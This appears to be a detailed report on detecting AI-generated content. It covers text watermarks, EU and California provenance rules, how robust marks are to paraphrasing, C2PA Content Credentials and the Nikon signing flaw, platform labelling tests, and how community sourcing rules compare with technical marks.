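Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models with text watermarks, from the newest, Claude Fable 5.2, to the much older Opus 3. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

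OpenAI started later and more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, and that developers anywhere could turn on the watermark for certain models, where it was off by default. So if two English Wikipedia contributors, one in Lyon and one in Chicago, asked ChatGPT the same question, only the answer in Lyon might have a watermark.

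Meta has a text watermark too, called TextSeal. Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, include it among the methods in production use. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta also uses signed metadata for images.

Public tools for checking watermarks are much further along for images than for text. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, and anyone can upload a file to its verification page. *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* (maxrave.dev) reports that Google says it has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and is adding checks to Search, Gemini and Chrome. But *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported on 20 November that most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's mark.

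Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations can ask for access, but a Wikipedia volunteer working alone probably couldn't. OpenAI reviews applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the prompt.

The companies have two reasons to be careful. First, people may treat a result as proof, and OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Second, someone trying to remove a mark could use a public detector to check whether they had succeeded. Milis and colleagues tested the second concern and found that a public detector creates a limited risk, because ordinary rephrasing already removes many marks. They propose splitting the key into a public half that anyone could check and a private half that the company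 would keep and use to spot tampering.

Closed detectors are particularly awkward for communities like Wikipedia, which want evidence that others can check. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the holder of the key can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result. Someone accused of pasting in chatbot text could ask an editor to recheck a footnote, but couldn't rerun the company's test.

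### Article 50 and its code of practice

Most of these text watermarks exist because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output, as far as is technically feasible, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The law doesn't prescribe a method, so companies may use watermarks, metadata, logs of what they have generated, or a combination.

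The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out in more detail how companies can comply. Anthropic, which signed it in July 2026, says the code has about 190 signatories. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act also applies to companies that don't sign.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty takes effect, and systems launched after this date must comply from the start |
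| After 2 August 2026 | A transition period for systems that were already on the market |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories must have a way for others to detect their watermarks |

The last date comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A signatory can offer access through a standard software interface, put a readable signpost in the content to identify which detector to use, or join a shared detection service. This could help a lot, because each company's detector currently reads only its own mark, so someone with a suspicious paragraph would have to check it with several companies.

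Under the code, marks should also withstand common processing, including paraphrasing and deliberate attempts to remove them, which is ambitious for text. In a May study, the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking methods on five criteria: how well they identify AI text, how well they resist editing, how reliable and hard to forge they are, how easily people can use and interpret them, and whether one detector could work across companies. It called the existing techniques promising, which does not mean that they meet all five criteria.

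Companies that build products on someone else's model can rely on the marks in that model, but remain responsible for complying. ArentFox Schiff adds that providers' terms of service must forbid users from removing the watermarks. That gives a company grounds to act against a customer, but won't do much about an account whose owner the company can't identify.

The press standards body IPTC (2026) reports that organisations using generative AI can sign up to separate commitments to label AI-generated or altered content with a common set of visible icons. The Act's definition of a "deployer" of AI excludes personal, non-professional use, so a volunteer who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an encyclopedia probably has no legal duty to label it. Any requirement to do so would have to come from the site's own rules.

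### Rewording, translation and compression

OpenAI gives the clearest figures. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics. Encyclopedia text may also be difficult, because names, dates and titles leave the model few choices. Anthropic makes a similar point about factual passages.

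Changing a few words weakens the mark quickly. In a test on 400-token texts, OpenAI's detection rate fell as follows:

| Words replaced with synonyms | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The fall is so steep partly because the detector uses the preceding words to work out which word the key would have produced, so replacing one word also disrupts the check on the words after it. If each choice depends on the previous three tokens, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves only about 32% of positions with both the original token and its original context. Cutting a passage or pasting it into another document does less damage, because the tokens inside the copied section still follow one another.

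*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark by having another language model paraphrase the marked texts. The detection rate fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had never been marked. An ordinary user could paraphrase a text in the same way just to make the prose smoother.

Translating text into another language and back can damage a watermark even more. *WeaveMark* (2026) describes a watermark that hides a 16-bit message in 200 tokens. The full message survived round-trip translation in 36.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for the best rival. This test is stricter than checking whether a watermark is present, because a single wrong bit counts as a failure.

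*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports much better results from a model trained to follow written instructions for watermarking its answers. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For the three kinds of mark, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 after translation into French and back, and between 0.80 and 0.87 after three rounds of paraphrasing. But a detector with an AUC of 0.85 may miss most marked texts if it is set to wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked ones, so these results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

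Image watermarks should be sturdier, since compressing a photograph leaves most of the picture intact. OpenAI describes them as more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot. But its help page lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the things that can degrade a watermark, and gives no failure rates, so a fact-checker can't tell from it how likely a watermark is to have survived in a picture that has been repeatedly cropped and reposted. OpenAI also says on that page that an audio clip may be too short to check.

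People can also deliberately remove watermarks, or forge them so that a text appears to come from a company that had nothing to do with it. Someone could use a forged watermark to discredit an accurate report that a person wrote, which is another reason not to treat a detection as conclusive.

### What the error rates mean in practice

As with AI-text detectors, a detection is more reliable when more of the texts are marked. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 new articles are AI-generated. If half of those 200 come from one company, and its detector catches 92% of its own unedited text, the detector will find 92 of the company's 100 articles and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. About one detection in eleven is false. If contributors have replaced a quarter of the words, the detector finds only 17 of the 100 but still wrongly flags about 9 others, so roughly a third of its detections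 are false.

In the same example, finding no watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the article. An article has a 20% chance of being AI-generated before the test. If the detector finds nothing, that chance falls to about 12% for unedited text, but only to about 19% if contributors have replaced a quarter of the words. Most of the unedited AI articles that the detector misses came from other companies' models.

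Checking a text with more companies' watermark detectors would find more AI text but also produce more false alarms. If ten independent detectors each had a 1% false positive rate, about 10% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one. A shared detection service would have to use stricter thresholds to prevent this, and would then miss more short or edited watermarked passages.

These calculations use OpenAI's figures because Anthropic had published none for Claude's watermark when The Next Web (2026) covered it in August. The article argued, reasonably, that the error rates determine how much weight an editor or teacher should give to a detection. Without those rates, editors should use a watermark only to choose which text to check, as Wiki Education does with Pangram.

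### Models that anyone can download

These watermarks depend on the company controlling the software that produces the text. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computer. If the watermark is a step in the software that picks each token, the person running the model can leave it out. A later rule cannot add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) searched for public statements about text watermarks on 14 September 2026 and found none for the versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Llama and Qwen it had used to generate text. These were fairly old models, and a company might use a watermark without announcing it. But an unannounced watermark doesn't help an editor, who wouldn't know which detector to use.

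One possible solution is to build the watermark into the model, so that it comes with the download. *OpenStamp* (2026) proposes this for open-source models and reports that its watermark was easier to detect after paraphrasing than the alternatives tested. The tests used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small, old models. Developers would have to choose to include the watermark, and a user with full control of the model can alter it. The watermark might still help against careless copying, since most people who download a model have no reason to remove it.

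The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed an alternative called "fuzzy provenance", in which a search tool looks for close matches between a text and existing records rather than for a hidden signal. FAS suggests that companies could let search engines index the output of their free chatbots, so that a reader could find the chatbot answer a paragraph came from. A close match would also be easier for an accused contributor to examine than a score from a closed detector. But people put private matters into chatbots, and publishing the answers could reveal them. The approach also wouldn't help with text from a model run on somebody's own computer, since nobody else has a record of its output.

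## Signed metadata: C2PA and Content Credentials

A signed record attached to a picture file can include which device took the photograph, when, and what an editor changed afterwards. A watermark has room for little more than a sign that a particular company's generator made the picture. But software can easily drop the signed record because it is stored alongside the picture data.

The C2PA standard defines how to write and check these records. The coalition's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to IPTC (2026), a press standards body that helps publishers adopt the system. The standard now also covers audio, documents and plain text, but most evidence on how it performs concerns pictures and video.

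### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose somebody photographs a flooded street with a phone that supports C2PA, and a newspaper crops the picture and publishes it. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, follows a photograph along much the same route. With the newspaper's part added from IPTC's account, the steps are:

1. The phone records a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the time and whether it came from a camera, an AI system or a combination.
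2. The phone computes hashes of the picture and the assertions. As with web archives, any later change produces a different hash.
3. The phone signs the hashes with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. It attaches a certificate linking the matching public key to the manufacturer. The signed package is a *manifest*.
4. The picture editor crops the photograph in Photoshop, which adds a second signed manifest. This one describes the crop and contains a hash of the first manifest.
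5. The newspaper adds a statement of its own identity, which it signs with a separate certificate.
6. A reader's software recomputes the hash of the picture, checks the signatures, and checks that the certificates trace back to an authority it trusts. For the manifests, this means an authority on the C2PA Trust List.

If somebody later uses a program that doesn't support C2PA to make the water look deeper, the picture will no longer match the hash in its record. They can replace the hash, but the signature will then fail because they don't have the private key. Their easiest option is to delete the whole record and post the picture without it, like any genuine picture that never had one. The signature therefore mainly protects readers who expect to find a record.

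Editing also means the reader has to trust that Photoshop checked the original and recorded the crop correctly. The reader has only the cropped picture, so their software can confirm that the first manifest is intact but can't recompute the hash of the uncropped original.

Certificates expire, so the system also uses trusted timestamps to show that a signature was made while the certificate was valid. Google's Pixel 10 phones can add these timestamps to photographs even when offline.

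### What a valid credential establishes

A valid credential shows that a particular signer vouched for a file's stated history and that the file hasn't changed since. Credentials are most useful for checking whether something really came from the organisation named on it. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. In October 2026 the British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it would trial them on some of its own content.

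The history in a manifest is only what the signer declared. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that a picture can have both a valid manifest asserting human authorship and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result. Software that compared the results would reveal the contradiction, but only if the generator had added a watermark and the watermark had survived.

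A credential also doesn't show that the photographed scene was real. A camera will correctly sign a picture of actors pretending to be flood victims, and it will also sign a picture of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses the screen problem by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional, though as of December 2026 it works only for still images.

A signed record can include a caption, which nobody can change without breaking the signature. But the signature doesn't cover the text of a social media post. Somebody could post the flood picture with its credentials intact and claim that it shows a different city. The credentials would still be valid, though a recorded place or date might help a fact-checker disprove the claim if the photographer had left those details in.

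### How a Nikon camera signed an AI picture

A signature is only as reliable as the device that produces it. In late August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. About a week later, the photography news site PetaPixel reported a serious flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one. *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that someone could use this mode to combine images from two Z6 III cameras, one of them without C2PA enabled, and get a picture that passed the authentication checks.

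Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, then used it to get a signature on an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image. It therefore had none of the glare or pixel patterns that may appear in a photograph of a screen. A real Nikon camera had signed the file with a real key, without Horshack breaking the cryptography, so the signature gave checking software no grounds to reject it.

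Nikon first responded by suspending the service that issued certificates, and apologised in a statement quoted in RedShark News' *Nikon suspends C2PA on Z6 III*. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

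heise online's *Photo news* reports that Horshack showed other checking sites still accepting the falsified images even after the revocation. The standard's design may partly explain this. An older C2PA security document, for version 2.0 of the standard, states that software can validate a manifest indefinitely, even if the signer's certificate has since expired or been revoked, and that checking for revocation when a manifest is created is optional. Indefinite validation is useful because an honest news photograph should remain verifiable after its certificate expires, but it can also keep a forgery valid.

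C2PA can limit a revocation to signatures made after a certain time, so if someone steals a key in June, the owner can keep earlier signatures valid. This wouldn't have helped much with the Z6 III, because the flaw was in the first version that could sign anything, which left no earlier reliable signatures to preserve. Revoking the certificates therefore withdrew support from genuine photographs as well.

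Nikon's mistake was not unique. In August 2026 Buchanan, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that C2PA checking software accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app has the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme currently defines. Buchanan warned that anyone could already make such a forgery without special hardware. Such forgeries are most dangerous in wars and court cases, where a valid camera signature would be especially persuasive and someone may well have a motive to forge one.

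### The security dispute

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed criticism in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which covers both the C2PA specification and software that implements it. They used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and checking whether it always achieves its security goals. They found that the current specifications don't achieve the goals C2PA claims for them. In a non-technical summary, they call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

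*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, makes a related complaint. *Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the technology consultancy Rubinlake, cites it as a warning against promising more security than these systems can deliver.

Supporters have answered such criticism in general terms. IPTC acknowledges problems in early versions of the specification but says recent versions have fixed them, for instance by requiring secure timestamps. It adds that C2PA uses the same kind of cryptography as internet banking, and that NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries have reviewed the underlying technology. These are fair points about the cryptography, but IPTC doesn't address the individual failures that Golaszewski and colleagues identified, and sound cryptography wouldn't have stopped the Nikon camera from signing the pug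 image.

Paquin (2025) makes a more limited defence in *Where are you from*, arguing that a forger can't cryptographically impersonate another signer but can mislead people with a similar name, as a fraudulent website might with an address one letter away from a bank's. Somebody therefore has to decide which signers deserve trust. C2PA's certification programme vets products before they can sign as trusted tools. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers but doesn't judge whether their reporting is true.

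Katz objects that companies such as Adobe both build the signing tools and help decide who counts as trustworthy, and suggests libraries, archives and museums as independent custodians. This would address the conflict of interest, though a library would still need engineers who could find a flaw like Nikon's. Katz also has an interest, as head of policy at Encypher, which sells provenance technology.

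Golaszewski and colleagues are probably right that a credential shouldn't settle a high-stakes case by itself, but it is still useful. A newspaper that receives a signed photograph has a named device, a time and possibly a place to investigate, which is more than it gets with a bare file.

### What happens when people upload AI content

Most files lose their signed records when they're uploaded, before anyone can dispute the signatures. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

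This was a single video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised to do so only for images.

The publication Indicator ran a larger test in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos.

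In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the label rates, and IPTC explains much of the variation:

| Platform | AI posts labelled | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
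| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed some of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest have the same score for different reasons. Google and OpenAI put their AI declaration in a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in a simpler metadata field designed by IPTC. LinkedIn reads the manifests but not IPTC's field. Pinterest reads IPTC's field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's manifests, which are more complicated. If each company's tools produced about a third of the test files, recognising two companies' files would give a score of 67%.

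Much of this failure should therefore be easy to fix. A platform that read the simple field and both kinds of manifest could label nearly all of this material without new detection technology. IPTC also recommends that AI companies write the declaration in both places.

Fixing this would not help detect files that have lost their records or that came from generators that never write them. Indicator used tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, and it did not try to disguise that output, so platforms would probably do worse than its figures suggest against people trying to deceive them.

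Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, although the two tests may not have used the same mix of tools and the rates may have changed since March. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported that YouTube was introducing software to detect undisclosed AI videos and label them automatically. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. Instagram has introduced optional tags for creators who use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, but anyone trying to deceive people will not use them.

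Partial labelling is risky if viewers assume everything without a label is real. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and a platform labels a third of those. Of the 933 posts without a label, 133 are AI-generated, or about one in seven.

### Why platforms and newsrooms lose the record

Platforms often lose the record by accident during ordinary image processing. A platform usually compresses an upload and makes several copies for different screens. Each copy has different picture data, so the hash in the original manifest no longer matches, and the copy would fail the check even if the platform carried the manifest over. The platform has to sign each new version with its own manifest, as the picture editor did in the earlier example.

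Storage is another reason. The blogger Goedecke notes that C2PA adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes, before counting the bandwidth needed to send them to every viewer. But the standard lets a signer keep the manifest outside the file, so a platform could send it only to people who ask for it.

Platforms may also read the record on upload and then discard it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms use C2PA data internally without displaying it. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" symbol that opens a summary of the record, but IPTC notes that the site strips the record from the picture itself. Users who download the picture therefore can't check the signature themselves.

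Newsrooms have similar trouble, as the organisation in the Princeton report found when its import and publishing software dropped the records. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes C2PA as a chain of custody from the camera lens to the reader's screen, so one incompatible program can break it. IPTC says publishers can configure most image delivery networks to keep the metadata, but must also sign every size of every picture. A publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, but most of the expense is in changing the newsroom's systems.

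### Finding a lost record again

*Durable* Content Credentials are meant to survive the loss of a file's metadata. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online registry and links it to the picture with either a watermark containing an identifier or a *fingerprint*, a code computed from what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the file.

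If a platform strips the manifest from the flood photograph, the reader's software can still find the record in the registry by reading the identifier in the pixels or computing the fingerprint. IPTC says such links can survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots.

The recovered record is weaker evidence than the original was. The compressed copy won't match the hash in the manifest, so the software can show only that the picture is probably a version of the registered one, not that it is unaltered. Watermarks and fingerprints can also miss real matches or report false ones. IPTC recommends storing a small copy of the original in the registry so that somebody can compare it with the compressed picture. In the flood example, this comparison would reveal a large change to the water level but might miss a small one.

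Finding the right registry is also awkward because C2PA requires verification software to query every registered watermarking system. A readable signpost to the right registry, one of the options in the EU's code of practice, could save most of that work. Adobe's TrustMark can provide one, but its method is public, so anyone can work out how to remove the signpost, which makes it better protection against careless platforms than against forgers.

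### How credentials affect viewers

Even when the record survives, most people don't see it. IPTC says credentials aren't shown by default, so a reader needs a browser extension or a site, such as LinkedIn, that displays them.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with provenance information. The information often lowered their trust in deceptive media, especially when it revealed that somebody had combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest media because they confused the credibility of the record with that of the media.

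Accurate pictures often end up with broken provenance records. If a newspaper's software resizes a signed photograph without signing it again, the photograph could look suspicious even though it is accurate. Removing the record altogether might do less harm.

IPTC also lists a more recent study of 6,000 participants in the United States, Britain and Norway, whose title gives its main result: *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. More trust is an improvement only if the sources deserve it. A propaganda outlet can sign its videos too, and it would benefit from a label that made viewers trust every signed video equally.

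Research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, described by the Post, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends research into displays that distinguish stronger provenance evidence from weaker evidence. Such displays would be better than a single symbol, because a signature from a secure camera and an AI declaration recovered through a watermark don't justify the same confidence.

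Supporters hope that viewers will eventually become suspicious of pictures that have no credentials. Whether this would be reasonable depends on how common credentials are. Suppose a feed contains 900 real photographs and 100 AI images, and none of the AI images has credentials. If 10% of the real photographs have credentials, then 11% of the pictures without them are AI-generated, hardly more than the 10% in the whole feed. If 90% of the real photographs have credentials, the figure rises to 53%. Missing credentials would then be a useful warning, but nearly half of the pictures without them would still be real.

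### Who pays for the record in lost privacy

Some of those genuine pictures would come from people who left the record out to protect themselves. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give investigative reporters her footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The record in her footage could identify her, even though she never used AI.

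C2PA makes most assertions optional and allows pseudonymous certificates and the removal of sensitive fields, but IPTC says many tools don't yet support this removal properly. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, C2PA recognises in its own assessment of potential harms that people could lose control of their personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

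For now IPTC advises news publishers to strip every existing record just before publication and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects the source, but it also removes the camera's signature, so readers can no longer check that a camera took the picture. They have to rely on the publisher's reputation instead, so the arrangement helps the BBC more than it helps an unknown freelancer or a small local paper.

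### California's rules for platforms and cameras

So far platforms have kept or dropped these records as they liked, but California's AI Transparency Act will soon restrict that. Katz gives three dates:

| Date | Who must act | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Embed disclosures in what their systems generate, and offer the public a free tool to check provenance |
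| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display standards-compliant provenance data, and not strip it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Create provenance records by default, with an option for users to turn them off |

The first duty took effect on the same day as the EU's marking rule. Ten days later, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

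The platform rule could make more difference, because many records disappear on platforms. As of early December 2026 it has not taken effect, so all the upload tests measured what platforms did voluntarily. The law doesn't require C2PA by name, but Katz expects many companies to use it to comply. A platform that resizes pictures will presumably have to sign the new versions, or keep the original record and link to it, because leaving the old metadata in place would make the check fail.

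The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A single product that broke the rules for a year would cost its maker about $1.8 million, which is a lot for a start-up but very little for Google or Meta. Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, so platforms could be penalised in more states.

The device rule would greatly increase the number of honest pictures with a record. Sony, Canon, Leica and Google already sell cameras or phones that can sign. Apple is the most important gap. In August 2026 Katz wrote that Apple hadn't committed to C2PA or publicly explained why not, though by October PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) listed it among the companies engaging with content authenticity efforts. The rule will put more pressure on Apple from 2028. The option to turn signing off protects people like the filmmaker,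 if they know about it before they start recording.

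## Community norms and technical marks on the same cases

Even if every new camera signed its pictures, a signature would settle only some of the four test items. Item A is a chatbot's sentence citing a real source that doesn't contain the claim, and item B is a genuine photograph with a false caption. Item C is an anonymous AI picture of an event that never happened, and item D is an accurate AI draft that a person has checked. The table shows the likely result of each defence on each item when it works as intended, and how it tends to fail.

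| Defence | A | B | C | D | Who must act, and how long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing rule | Failed verification | No source for the caption | No source | Accepted | Contributor and editor; minutes per footnote | Nobody opens the source |
| Source rating | Accepted | Depends on who posted it | Rejected | Accepted | Editors; days or weeks per site, then seconds | New sites have no rating |
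| Archive snapshot | Shows the claim was never on the page | May show the photo is older than the event | May show the picture is older than the event | Preserves the evidence | Bot or reader; seconds | No copy, or an altered one |
| Ban on AI text | Removed | No effect | Needs a separate image rule | Removed | Editor; minutes | Reworded text escapes |
| Disclosure rule | Declared as AI | No effect | Declared, if the poster is honest | Declared as AI | Contributor; seconds | Contributors keep quiet |
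| Tracing and Community Notes | Rarely used | Finds the original | Finds the maker or an older copy | Rarely used | Fact-checkers, or note writers and raters; hours to days | A new fake has no older copy |
| AI detector | Probably AI | Probably real | Probably AI | Probably AI | Anyone; seconds | Wrong guesses |
| Watermark | AI, if marked | Nothing found | AI, if marked | AI, if marked | AI company, then whoever has the detector; seconds | Unmarked models, rewording |
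| Content Credentials | Usually nothing | Valid camera record | AI record, if it survives | Usually nothing | Toolmaker and platform; seconds | Platforms strip the record |

Only the sourcing rule gives the right result for all four items, and only if somebody opens the sources behind A and D. But the rule would also exclude a genuine photograph of a flood posted anonymously by a witness, because, like item C, it has no source that others can check. An encyclopedia can wait for a newspaper to confirm the flood, but people living downstream need to know sooner.

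The technical marks can't distinguish item A from item D, and no result from the checking software concerns the caption in item B. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a C2PA check can find a record that matches the file, a record that doesn't match, or no record. A watermark check has five possible results, most of which combine the watermark with the state of the C2PA record.

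Three recent cases are close to items B and C. In October 2026 people shared a blurry video of what they said was an attack on Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the day after an election. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Attack On Netanyahu In October 2026* (2026), published on the day of the supposed attack, traced it to Bulgaria in 2013, when somebody attacked the politician Ahmed Dogan during a speech. C2PA didn't exist in 2013, so the recording had no credentials, and a watermark detector would correctly have found nothing.

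Technical tools did better the week before with a picture of Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard plan involving Spain. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) reports that an online tool attributed the picture to OpenAI's tools. Lead Stories also looked for news reports of a real photograph and found none, but their absence alone would have been weaker evidence.

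The third case involved a video with no known generator and no older copy. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026), published a day after the video, relied on visible glitches and a detector's 97.2% rating, both of which will become weaker evidence as generators improve.

### The argument for relying on sourcing rules

The case for putting sourcing rules first rests on four premises:

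1. The harm lies in unsupported claims, not in machine authorship.
2. People can check support without knowing who the author is.
3. A community can afford the checks.
4. Enough sources remain that are not synthetic.

Item D is a good reason to believe that machine authorship isn't the harm, since nobody is worse off for reading an accurate, checked sentence. This is less clear for video. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw one of three videos with the same false message about a politician: a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person), a crude edit, or a real video in a false context. People didn't find the deepfake or the crude edit very credible, but both still left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also damaged their opinion of the politician. LeeYouk (2026) suggests in *Unspectacular Feed* that spectacular synthetic pictures of war and disaster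 may also lead viewers to underestimate real events that look less dramatic. Both harms depend on how the item was made as well as on the missing support, so the premise is sound for encyclopedia text but only partly true of pictures.

Checking support without knowing the author also works best for text, because any reader can open the cited page. A recording is harder to check this way because it is itself the source. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted audio in which Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers later found that it was AI-generated. The accusation rested on the recording, so nobody could judge whether it was supported without establishing where the recording came from. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of replies to the post mentioned AI. People mostly distrusted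 the post because it clashed with their politics, which led them to the right conclusion here but would also lead them to reject a genuine recording.

The most obvious difficulty is the work of checking. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli: "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it." About half of Wiki Education's staff needed a month to work through 178 flagged articles. But a community doesn't have to verify everything if, like Wikipedia, it puts the burden of proof on the contributor. On a social network, where anyone can post without a source, the burden mostly falls on whoever objects.

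Enough sound sources remain for most established subjects, but this is least certain for local news and events of the past few days. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of widely viewed online content is fake. An encyclopedia can use books, journals and established newspapers instead, and AI text was much less common on the web's most central sites than on its fringes. The 30,000 Wikipedia references to AI-generated French sites show that editors don't always choose well, but better sources often exist. Losing access to them may become the bigger problem, since publishers are blocking the Wayback Machine and English Wikipedia's editors no longer trust archive.today.

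### The argument for relying on technical marks

The argument for marks also has four premises: generators mark their output, the marks survive, platforms show them, and readers interpret them correctly. A mark helps a reader only if all four hold for the same picture, so each possible failure lowers the chance that the mark helps.

The largest AI companies now mark the pictures their systems generate in some way, and the law is pushing others to do the same. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, note that the EU's marking duty came with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. That period would have ended at the start of December 2026. But anyone who wants to deceive people can still run an open-weight model without a watermark.

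Many marks don't survive copying and editing, and platforms don't reliably show those that do. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The 61% figure is near the top of the 14% to 67% range in Indicator's spring test, although the tests covered different platforms and tools.

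The platforms did worse on posts already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 posts, chosen from 10,722 collected with keywords about AI and subjects such as elections and public health. The deepfakes that the experts found on such sensitive subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them. This rate was probably lower than the 61% because many of these deepfakes had lost their marks before anyone uploaded them, or never had any.

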